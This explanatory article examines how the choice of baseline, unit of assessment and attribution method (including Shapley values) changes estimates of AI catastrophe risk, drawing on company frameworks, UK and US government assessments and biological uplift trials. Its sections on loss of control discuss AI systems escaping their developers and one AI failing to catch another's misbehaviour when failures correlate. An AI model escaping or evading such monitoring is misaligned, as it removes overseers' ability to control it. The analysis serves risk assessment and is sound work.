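# Baselines and counterfactuals in national estimates of AI catastrophe risk

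## What is a risk estimate measured against?

AI catastrophe risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes, or helps someone cause, harm on a very large scale. Assessors most often study scenarios such as biological weapons made with a model's help, cyberattacks on power or water systems, and AI systems that escape the control of the people running them. AI companies began publishing frameworks for assessing such risks in late 2023, and governments now test new models and discuss AI in their national risk assessments. To estimate how much risk a system adds, assessors have to compare the world with that system to a baseline, which is a world without it.

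Suppose two governments examine the same new language model for its use in planning a biological attack. They agree that the chance of a mass-casualty attack in the next five years would be 1.0% if attackers had only internet search, 1.4% if they had search and the best models that anyone can download, and 1.5% if they had search and the new model, with or without the downloadable ones. The first government compares the new model with internet search and reports an added risk of 0.5 percentage points. The second compares it with what people can already download and reports 0.1. The figures differ only because the governments chose different baselines, but a minister who saw both might conclude that the experts disagree about the model.

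The governments and their numbers are invented, but the difference in method exists in practice. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) collects the relevant passages from AI companies' safety frameworks. Amazon asks what a model adds to publicly available research and tools "such as internet search", while Microsoft asks what it adds to existing tools and information, including models already available for download.

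### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total probability of a particular catastrophe in a particular period. Both must be specified, because people use the same words for very different events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that "p(doom)", the insiders' shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, means literal extinction to some people and something short of that to others. The British government's risk register counts an event with more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic.

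Marginal risk is the part of the absolute risk that one thing adds. For a system x and a baseline world B:

marginal risk of x against B = R(B with x) − R(B)

R stands for the absolute risk in the world named in the brackets. The first government calculated 1.5 − 1.0, and the second calculated 1.5 − 1.4. The result is negative if x prevents more catastrophes than it causes. The two worlds must differ only in x. An assessor who subtracted the risk in a search-only world from the risk in today's world would attribute to the new model the risk that downloadable models had already added.

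Some researchers instead define risk as expected harm, weighting each possible outcome by its probability and severity. The subtraction works the same way under this definition. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, defines risk this way and adds that it depends not only on the model but also on the data, the computing power and the conditions of deployment.

Assessors often prefer marginal risk because absolute risk is hard to estimate. Williams and colleagues point out that catastrophic outcomes are rare, depend on context and leave little evidence. A comparison can require less evidence. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) at the Australian research agency CSIRO make a similar case for ordinary AI deployments. They argue that when nobody can establish the right answers because outcomes arrive late or never, an organisation can still compare the new system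 with the process it would replace.

Assessments of catastrophic risk usually measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. If 10% of a test group complete a step in making a pathogen with internet search, and 20% do so with the model, the model has doubled the success rate. This result doesn't depend on how many people want to attempt an attack. To turn uplift into marginal risk, an assessor must multiply by the number of attempts, so two assessors whose guesses about attempts differ tenfold will report marginal risks that differ tenfold. Companies mostly stop before this step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers most often base their limits on a model's capabilities, which they use as a proxy for risk.

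Estimates of marginal risk leave out the total risk, which other dangerous industries set limits on. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and the British nuclear rule that a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. A regulator who knows only that a new reactor or AI model adds little to the danger from existing ones cannot apply such a limit.

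### Three baseline worlds

An AI model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it acquires in training, and they determine how it behaves. Developers release models in two main ways. They can let anyone download the weights and run the model on their own machines (an open-weight model), or they can offer access only through their own service (a closed model). The distinction matters mainly because of safeguards, the measures that stop a model from being used for harm, such as trained refusals, input and output filters, and account bans. The developer of a closed model can tighten these after release. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall downloaded copies or ban the people running them, who can remove the filters and often train the refusals away.

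A no-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems. Nobody can observe that world, so assessors approximate it with people who have only the internet, or with technology as it stood in 2023. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the baseline from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review, then adds language models to each scenario. The paper acknowledges that the method applies differently to loss of control. A world without AI contains no AI to lose control of, so the baseline risk is zero, the marginal risk equals the absolute risk, and the assessor still has to estimate all of it.

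An open-weight baseline is a world that already contains the most capable models anyone can download. A rival baseline is a world that already contains the systems of competing companies or countries, including closed ones; several companies' frameworks allow weaker safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. Williams and colleagues also list human performance on a task and a developer's own previous model as baselines. The UK's AI Security Institute used the previous model in 2024 when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

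A baseline can also be fixed at one date or rolling, meaning that assessors update it as new systems appear. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, prefers neither outright. In its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Forum says a fixed baseline gives clear benchmarks but could handicap careful developers if others proceed with weaker safeguards. Rolling baselines allow what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many models each add an acceptable amount of risk and each then becomes part of the baseline for the next. This unmeasured growth in total risk is baseline drift, and it is Alaga and Chen's main concern in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*.

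### The past and the alternative future

A baseline such as "technology as of 2023" describes the past, so an assessor's account of it can be factually right or wrong. A counterfactual is a prediction of what would have happened without the system or decision being judged. The two differ whenever the world would have changed even without that system or decision.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to block a model that would add 0.1 percentage points of risk in each of the next five years. Compared with the level of risk just before release, the model adds 0.5 points over the period. But suppose also that another developer will release an equally capable and equally unguarded model in six months, and that one such model is enough for anyone who wants to misuse it. Blocking the first model then avoids only half a year's added risk, or 0.05 points. Both figures are correct. The 0.5 points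 is the risk added by having such a model in the world, and the 0.05 points is the part of that risk this government can prevent by blocking the release.

The second figure depends on the six months, which is a forecast of what rivals will do. That forecast is convenient for a developer. If each of several companies expects the others to release regardless, each can conclude that its own release changes little, even where all would have held back together. Past releases give some evidence of how quickly rivals catch up, but they cannot show what rivals would have done if the leading model had never come out.

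Even a world without AI is hard to describe as a counterfactual, because it must be a version of the present or the future rather than a repeat of 2023. The Frontier Model Forum notes that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that some respondents thought AI was so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others rejected that premise and saw large risks unrelated to AI. People who disagree this much about R(B) will disagree about marginal risk even if they agree entirely about the world with AI.

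### The unit of assessment

Choosing a baseline determines B, but the assessor must also choose x, the unit of assessment, which might be one model, one company, one country's AI sector or all AI everywhere. This choice gets less attention than the baseline but can matter as much, because the marginal risks of the parts may not add up to the marginal risk of the whole.

Williams and colleagues imagine a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event. A second such model could roughly double the probability. If the chances are independent, two models give a probability of 1.99% and twenty give about 18%. An assessor who judges each model separately would report 1% every time and miss the combined risk from the sector. Assuming independence may understate that risk, since escaped systems might make one another more dangerous.

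With misuse, by contrast, the marginal risks of individual models can add up to less than their combined risk. Suppose two models are equally useful to an attacker, and that either one raises the risk from 1.0% to 1.5%, with no further increase from having both. Each model adds nothing if the baseline already includes the other, but together they add half a percentage point. Two companies could therefore each truthfully report a marginal risk of zero while the public bore the whole increase. The same problem arises in law. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine can argue that its own dust made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

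The sharpest criticism of marginal risk comes from *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose author regards the concept as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. The post describes a badly secured laboratory that works on making pathogens more dangerous and has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and it argues that the carelessness of other laboratories does not excuse this one. That seems right, but the marginal risk formula does not excuse it either. If there are already nine equally careless laboratories and accidents are independent, the tenth still adds about 0.9 percentage points to the monthly chance of a pandemic.

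A later exchange under the post raises a more serious problem. One commenter suggested that, with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times lower than the total. In the reply's example, three developers each pose an independent risk of 80%. The total risk is then 99.2%, but two developers alone would bring it to 96%, so the third adds 3.2 points, about a thirty-first of the total. Its marginal risk is small because disaster is already nearly certain without it. A low marginal risk can therefore mean either that a system is safe or that disaster is likely even without it, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

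### What governments have published

A national estimate of AI catastrophe risk is usually a comparison of what models can do, or a public body's qualitative judgement about how AI might make existing dangers worse, rather than a probability. "National" is also ambiguous, because a government may be judging the AI its own companies build or the harm that anyone's AI could do to its people.

The main American and British public assessments contain no numerical probability of AI catastrophe, with or without a stated baseline. One could still exist in another government's assessment or in a classified one.

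The American assessment gives numbers for other catastrophes but not for AI. A 2022 law required the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years, and the department commissioned the research organisation RAND to do the analysis. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) put a supervolcanic eruption of the largest class at about once in 15,000 years and a three-kilometre asteroid impact at about once in 10 million. For nuclear war this century, they report published estimates from negligible to more than 80%. They give no range for AI and call the likelihood "deeply uncertain". They argue that the risk is entirely new and that even structured surveys of experts would probably be inadequate, and they say they would have low confidence in any probability for the foreseeable future. Their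 findings do not necessarily represent the department's official opinion.

The UK government estimates the likelihood of many national risks but handles AI separately. Its *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) places 95 risks in likelihood bands, over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two for malicious acts. A pandemic is in the 5% to 25% band. The government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term pressure without a single date or event. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) explains that probabilistic methods work less well for such risks. The chapter on AI mentions bioweapon design and more sophisticated cyberattacks, but gives no likelihood for either and names no baseline. Dan Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the science department keeps its own AI risk register, which includes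 loss-of-control scenarios.

AI enters the British numbers indirectly. Officials who assess an acute risk, such as a cyberattack, must show how chronic risks make it worse, so the published likelihood should include some contribution from AI. But that likelihood is an absolute risk, and nobody has published the figure without AI's contribution. The likelihood bands are also so wide that AI could raise a risk from 6% to 24% without moving it into the next band.

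Numerical estimates exist outside government. Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech surveyed 272 experts, who judged catastrophic outcomes from AI at least 10% likely within five years (University of Queensland, 2026). This is an estimate of absolute risk, and it rests on judgement. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that such judgements may be the best evidence available but notes that experts are often guessing because so little empirical evidence exists.

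## How much can the baseline alone change the answer?

The choice of baseline can change a marginal risk eightfold even when everyone agrees on the facts. In an invented example, the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 0.10% in a world without AI, 0.30% once open-weight models exist, and 0.45% once a rival's system exists too. A developer then releases a new model, and the probability rises to 0.50%. Assume the new model can do everything the older systems can, so the probability with it would be 0.50% whether or not the older systems existed.

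| Baseline | Risk in the baseline | Risk with the new model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.10% | 0.50% | 0.40 points | 5.0 |
| Open-weight models | 0.30% | 0.50% | 0.20 points | 1.7 |
| Open-weight models and the rival's system | 0.45% | 0.50% | 0.05 points | 1.1 |

A regulator who allowed each new model to add at most 0.10 percentage points would approve this one if the increase were measured against the rival baseline, and reject it if either of the other two were used. If the rival's system had already brought the probability to 0.49%, the largest answer would be forty times the smallest, rather than eight times.

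The 0.40 figure depends on the assumption about the older systems. Suppose instead that some attackers need tools that only open-weight models provide, so that the new model alone would bring the probability to 0.42%. The new model's marginal risk against the no-AI baseline would then be 0.32 percentage points, and 0.40 would be the risk added by all the AI systems together.

### Ratios and differences

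The developer in the example could truthfully report that the new model makes a catastrophe five times as likely, makes it 11% more likely, or adds 0.05 percentage points to its annual probability. Most readers would find the first alarming and the last negligible, though 0.05 points is 5,000 expected deaths a year if the catastrophe would kill ten million people.

Ratios are most misleading when the baseline is close to zero. Suppose AI raises the probability of one kind of attack from 0.001% to 0.01%, and of another, equally deadly kind from 1% to 1.5%. The first probability grows tenfold and the second by only half, but the second increase adds more than fifty times as many expected deaths. The same problem arises in climate science. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) compared 213 heatwaves with what the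 climate of 1850–1900 would have produced. By its median estimates, climate change made 55 of them at least 10,000 times more likely, mainly because such heat was almost impossible before. For one of these, the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, the lower end of the range is a factor of only seven. When the baseline is tiny, a small error in it changes the ratio enormously. For loss of control, the ratio is undefined because the no-AI baseline is zero.

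Ratios help compare how AI affects very different threats. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing to state espionage, and divided the expected yearly losses with AI by those with little or no AI. The best AI systems of the time raised expected losses in seven of the nine. The ratios show where AI makes the largest proportional difference, but a government deciding where to spend money also needs to know how large the losses are.

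Percentages can also fail to add up even when the underlying harms do. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20% of a population has an exposure that doubles the risk of cancer, 30% has another that triples it, and nobody has both. It calculates that the first exposure accounts for 16.7% of cancers and the second for 37.5%, or 54.2% in total. Calculated together, they account for about 44%. The separate percentages are too high, even though no case has two causes, because each calculation leaves the cases caused by the other exposure out of the total.

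### Two countries and one rise in risk

The problem gets harder when several parties each want to know their own share of the added risk. In another invented example, the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 0.10% if neither of two countries has an advanced AI system, 0.50% if only the leader has one, 0.40% if only the follower has one, and 0.55% if both do. Together, the two systems raise the probability by 0.45 percentage points.

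One way to divide the rise is to count each country last, by asking how much lower the risk would be if that country alone had no system. This is a marginal risk against a rival baseline. It is 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15 points for the leader and 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 for the follower. These add up to 0.20 points, which leaves 0.25 of the rise assigned to neither country. Another way is to count each country first, by asking how much its system would add to the risk in a world with neither system. This is a marginal risk against a no-AI baseline. It is 0.40 for the leader and 0.30 for the follower, which together exceed the whole rise by 0.25.

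| Method | Leader | Follower | Total charged | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting each last | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Counting each first | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Shapley value | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Both errors are 0.25 points because they come from the same overlap. Of the 0.45-point rise, 0.15 points would occur only with the leader's system, 0.05 only with the follower's, and 0.25 with either, perhaps because some attackers would use whichever system they could get. Counting each country last leaves out the overlap, while counting each first includes it twice. The Shapley value averages a party's contribution over every order in which the parties could be added. With two countries, it is the average of counting first and counting last, so it assigns half of the overlap to each country.

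Lawyers call a harm overdetermined when removing any one of its causes would not have prevented it. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses the standard example, in which two campers each fail to put out a fire, and the fires merge and destroy a lodge that either would have destroyed alone. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act, and neither camper is a cause under that test. American legal guidance treats both as causes anyway. Ferey and Dehez argue that someone can contribute to a harm without having been necessary for it, and they propose the Shapley value as a measure of that contribution.

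*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives an example in which ten people each replicate GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, and release it to the public. The first release does all the damage. If each person's release is compared with a baseline in which the other nine still release the model, nobody is assigned any of the damage, while the Shapley value assigns each person a tenth of it.

Assessors could also assign risk to countries in the order in which their systems appeared. If the leader came first, it would get 0.40 points and the follower 0.05. If the follower came first, it would get 0.30 and the leader 0.15. Both orders total 0.45, but whichever country came first gets the whole overlap. A rolling baseline works this way, since it compares each new system with everything before it. Epidemiologists have used the same method for diseases with several causes. *Partitioning the population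 attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* describes an example in which smoking accounts for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together account for 51.2%. If smoking is counted first, dust gets only the remaining 10.0%. Averaging over both orders again gives shares that add up to the combined total.

Climate researchers have had to choose among these methods since 1997, when Brazil proposed tying countries' emission targets to the warming they had caused. Their estimates overlap because a tonne of methane traps less additional heat when the air already contains a lot of it, so each country's emissions look less harmful once everyone else's are in the baseline. Wheatley (2025), in *Methane and the Warming Blame Game*, finds that counting each group of countries last leaves 3.2% of warming unassigned. That is equivalent to about 50 billion tonnes of carbon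 dioxide, far more than most countries have ever emitted. For methane alone, the unassigned share is about a fifth.

In the invented AI example, counting last leaves 56% of the rise unassigned. In *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change*, Trudinger and Enting (2005) compared seven ways of dividing up warming and found that the results typically differed by no more than a few percent. The choice of method matters much more in the AI example because the overlap is much larger. Nobody has measured the overlap between national AI systems well enough to know whether the choice would matter as little for them as it does for warming.

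### What the Shapley value assumes

For more than two systems, the Shapley value needs a general formula. The one Wheatley uses for countries' emissions works equally well for AI systems:

share of x = sum over every group S of the other systems of w(S) × [R(S with x) − R(S)]

R is the absolute risk when only the systems in the brackets exist. The sum includes the case in which S is empty. The weight w(S) is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, where n is the number of systems and s is the number in S. This is the fraction of all possible arrival orders in which the systems before x are exactly those in S.

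We can apply this to the three systems in the first example if we assume that the risk always depends on the most dangerous system present, so that the rival's system alone would produce a risk of 0.45%. Any of the three would have caused the first 0.20 points of the rise, so each is assigned a third of those points. The rival's system and the new model are each assigned half of the next 0.15 points, and the new model is assigned all of the last 0.05. The new model's share is about 0.19 points, the rival's is 0.14, and the open-weight models' is 0.07. These add up to the full 0.40, and 0.19 is a fourth defensible answer to how much the new model adds.

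The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry gives three axioms that only the Shapley formula satisfies together. The shares must add up to the total, with nothing assigned to a party that never makes a difference. Parties with interchangeable roles must receive equal shares. A party's share of two separate harms combined must equal the sum of its shares of each.

The axiom about interchangeable parties is the easiest to dispute when applied to AI. It doesn't account for who came first, who took precautions or who could have known better. Two equally dangerous systems get equal shares even if one developer spent years on safeguards and the other copied the result in a month. A weighted version of the Shapley value can treat parties differently, and Ferey and Dehez (2016) show in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* that the weights can represent a court's judgement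 about responsibility. But somebody has to choose the weights, and rival countries would probably disagree about them as much as they disagree about baselines.

The shares also depend on who counts as a party. Suppose the leader's system in the two-country example is two systems from different companies, either of which could produce the leader's whole effect. The follower now splits the 0.25-point overlap with two parties instead of one, so its share falls from 0.175 points to 0.133, while the combined share of the leader's two companies rises from 0.275 points to 0.317. Sempere found a similar effect in a vaccination example, where an aid organisation's share fell from 250,000 people vaccinated to about 45,000 when the government counted as ten agencies instead of one.

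Getting the necessary information is a more practical obstacle. Two countries require four risk estimates, one for each combination of their systems being present or absent. Ten developers require 1,024, nearly all of them for worlds that never existed. Wheatley could calculate the equivalent for fifteen groups because climate models can simulate a world without a given country's emissions, but no comparable model exists for AI catastrophes.

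A method that needs less computation is to average each party's contribution when counted first and when counted last, even when there are more than two parties. Quilcaille and colleagues did this for 180 fossil fuel and cement producers, and the sum of the contributions matched the total probability for all but one heatwave. Wheatley found that the average was close to the Shapley value for most countries. But the method works badly when the contributions overlap a lot. For the three AI systems above, it gives shares of 0.225, 0.175 and 0.10 points, which add up to 0.50 when the actual rise is 0.40.

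Even a correct Shapley value can mislead a government that is choosing which risk to reduce. Sempere recommends that people maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. But suppose the leader's system will remain in place, and a government can either stop the follower's system or fix an unrelated hazard that adds 0.10 points, but not both. Stopping the follower's system would prevent only 0.05 points, although its Shapley share is 0.175, so the government should fix the other hazard. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing a bill, such as the cost of a shared monitoring system, among parties that have together created a risk.

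*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (2021) finds that liability based on the Shapley value gives the best incentives for precaution when the people causing a harm act at the same time. AI developers release their systems one after another and watch what the others do, so the result may not apply to them.

### Misuse and loss of control

How much the baseline matters depends on the kind of catastrophe. In misuse, one good model can often replace another, so the risks from different models overlap heavily and the marginal risk of any one model changes greatly with the baseline. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) relies on this when it says that an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible.

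Loss of control can work differently, because each system may be a separate chance of failure. Murray and colleagues use the standard formula for two independent events:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

When failures are rare and independent, the choice of baseline barely changes the answer. Two systems with a 1% risk each have the combined risk of 1.99% mentioned earlier. Counting a system first attributes 1.00 percentage point of that risk to it, and counting it last attributes 0.99, a difference of 0.01 points.

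But AI systems may not fail independently. Most leading developers use similar training methods, and a flaw in a shared method could affect all their systems at once. If two systems, A and B, each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 2% minus the chance that both fail. If B fails half the time when A fails, the total is 1.5%, so B adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk from A. If they always fail together, the total is 1%, so B adds no risk.

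Assessors are more likely to face something in between. Suppose the shared training method has a 10% chance of being unsafe. If it is unsafe, each system built with it has a 10% chance of escaping, independently of the others. If it is safe, none will escape. Each system still has a 1% risk on its own. Two systems have a combined risk of 1.9%, close to the 1.99% they would have if they were independent. Twenty have a combined risk of 8.8%, about half the 18.2% they would have if they were independent, and adding more systems can't raise the risk above 10%.

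Correlation between failures makes it less likely that at least one system fails but more likely that all of them fail together, so it doesn't necessarily make them safer. If a developer relies on one AI system to catch another's misbehaviour, a catastrophe may require both to fail. Two independent systems with a 1% risk each would both fail 0.01% of the time. If they always failed together, both would fail 1% of the time, a hundred times as often.

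A second system can also make the first more dangerous. If competition led both developers to cut corners, and each system's risk rose from 1% to 1.5%, the combined risk would be 2.98%. The second system would have added 1.98 percentage points, although its own chance of failure is 1.5%. An assessor who tested only the second system would miss the increase it caused in the first system's risk.

### When the other developers react

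The same omission affects the three-developer calculation in the LessWrong comments. The earlier figures of 99.2% for three developers and 96% for two are the chances that at least one builds a superintelligence that could kill everyone. In the full calculation, the outcome then depends on the first developer to build one, which has only a 10% chance of having made its system safe enough. The probability of doom is therefore 0.9 × 99.2% = 89.28% with three developers and 0.9 × 96% = 86.4% with two.

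The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a single developer would bring the risk to 72%, so the first adds most of the risk. Treating each of the three as the last to be added would attribute 8.64 points to them in total and leave more than 80 points unattributed. The Shapley value would attribute 29.76 points to each.

Both sides of the exchange accepted that the calculation leaves out coordination. It holds the other two developers' behaviour fixed, but they might have agreed to stop if the third had stayed out. Each additional developer is also one more that might break an agreement.

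Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how AI companies might react to one another. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every company. The paper takes its main risk figure from a scenario in which three racing companies face a 75% chance of catastrophe, so the results illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate the real danger. With two companies, the risk is 53%. The third adds 22 points entirely because all of them race harder, since the model is set up so that an extra company adds no risk if everyone keeps the same pace. The risk would be 6% under a common rule that set the best shared pace for the companies.

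Gan also asks why the companies go so fast. One cause is the contest for the prize, and the other is that each company takes account of only its own share of the danger it creates. How much each cause contributes depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest from the full race cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the companies already took account of all the danger they created, removing the contest would cut the risk from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the gap. The contest's Shapley share, the average over the two orders, is 65%.

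The errors here run in the opposite direction from those in the two-country example. Counting each cause last assigns 63 points to the contest and 42 to the neglected danger, a total of 105 points when the gap is only 69. The two causes reinforce each other, so removing either one also removes the extra risk they produce together, and this method counts that extra risk twice. Marginal risks measured against a rival baseline could therefore add up to more than the total if each new system mainly makes everyone else hurry.

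## What does it take to measure against a world without AI?

Assessors can approximate a world without AI in two ways. They can run an experiment in which some people use an AI system while a control group has only the internet. They can also build a mathematical model of how a catastrophe would happen, estimate its numbers from past events and expert judgement as if AI did not exist, and then adjust them for AI. The experiment measures only how well people do a particular task. The model can estimate the whole risk of a scenario, but many of its numbers are expert opinion.

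### Experiments with an internet-only control group

In one of the early experiments, RAND had teams play terrorists planning a biological attack (Mouton, Lucas and Guest 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Walsh (2024) describes the design in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. There were four scenarios and 15 teams of three, and everyone could use the internet. In each scenario, one team also had a chatbot and another had a different one. The teams with chatbots did not produce significantly better plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials, gives a p-value of 0.64. If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as RAND's in 64% of such experiments.

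RAND concluded that the language models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement, because the study tested only planning. With fifteen teams, the study could also detect only a large effect, and its participants used public chatbots that refused some of their requests. At about the same time, OpenAI published a larger trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. It used a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with AI scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

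Later trials found larger effects on written work. Anthropic compares its Claude models with the internet because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. With groups this small, one or two unusually able people can change the ratio substantially.

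AI also helps experts. In a 2026 trial of 33 biologists with doctorates, run for the Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic found that those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, while those with only the internet scored 0.37. Graders still judged none of the plans fully workable.

Far fewer trials have tested whether AI helps people carry out a plan in a laboratory than whether it helps them write one. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a common three-day procedure to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology lab. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would still give the AI group a lead at least this large about a quarter of the time. The researchers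 call the trial a pilot and advise others to choose tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete. If most of the control group succeeds, AI can raise the success rate only slightly.

The largest laboratory trial so far had the opposite problem. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to spend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that stand in for the skills needed to make a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

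Those numbers are too small to show that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rate they saw in the control group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is evidence against a very large uplift from mid-2025 models, but compatible with a moderate uplift or none.

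A computer-based trial that same month gave a much clearer result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models.

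The two trials probably got different results because knowing how to do a task is not the same as being able to do it. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI lost confidence in it, while people without it became surer that it would have helped them. But both trials used models from 2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still relied on these two trials for its evidence about novices. By June 2026, Anthropic had already judged that its newer Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The trials can't show whether that judgment is right, because they tested older models with novices.

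Even with a precise result, a government would still have to decide how much uplift is too much. Companies' frameworks usually set their limits at "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) acknowledges that these words are ambiguous and that each developer has to judge what they mean.

### Building the baseline from a risk model

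An uplift trial measures how often people succeed, but the risk also depends on how many people try, how often they try and how much damage they do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the nonprofit SaferAI, sets out a way to estimate all four. Assessors begin with a specific scenario, defined by an attacker, a target and a method, such as a criminal group using ransomware against a small company. They then calculate:

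expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product. If an attack has k steps, and p₁ to pₖ are the chances of completing each step after the ones before it, the chance of success is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ. Assessors estimate every number without AI, estimate it again with AI, and compare the two totals. Here is an invented example:

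| Parameter | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 25 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 15% |
| Damage per success | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $36 million |

The marginal risk is $26 million a year. No single parameter rises by more than 60%, but the total rises by a factor of 3.6 because the increases multiply. An uplift trial would have measured only the change from 10% to 15%.

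Assessors rely on historical records and an expert's review to fill in the column without AI. The records are often thin even for common crimes. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the best estimate of an attacker's chance of completing one step is 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%. The paper explains the estimates for three of the scenario's steps, and each explanation includes a warning that the source material is weak. The best estimates give an attacker a 32% chance of completing all three. That chance would be about 4% if every estimate were at the bottom of its range and 77% if every estimate were at the top. Those extremes are unlikely, but they show how uncertain the baseline is before anyone has considered AI.

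The historical record is even less useful for estimating the baseline risk of rare catastrophes. Suppose no attack of a certain kind has happened in 30 years. If the true yearly probability were 9.5%, there would still be a 5% chance of no attacks in that time. The record therefore cannot rule out a baseline of several percent a year or distinguish it from one a thousand times smaller.

SaferAI tested whether its expert review would catch bad estimates. The researchers altered three of the 12 probabilities that one cybersecurity expert had to check, and rewrote the reasoning to match. They raised two, from 50% to 85% and from 70% to 90%, and lowered the third from 90% to 25%. The expert called the two raised estimates a little high and argued that the step with the lowered probability would not be much of an obstacle. The researchers concluded that the process works as planned, at least for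 cyberattacks.

The test is weaker than that conclusion suggests. According to an appendix, the researchers had warned the expert that the scenario might contain falsified values. The published log covers only the three altered estimates, so readers can't tell how often the expert also objected to genuine ones. The corrections were also vague. The expert suggested 60% in place of the first figure but gave no number for the second, and someone who finds 90% a little high might have chosen 85% rather than the original 70%. With a single reviewer, the test shows that a forewarned expert can notice large errors, but not how accurate the remaining estimates are.

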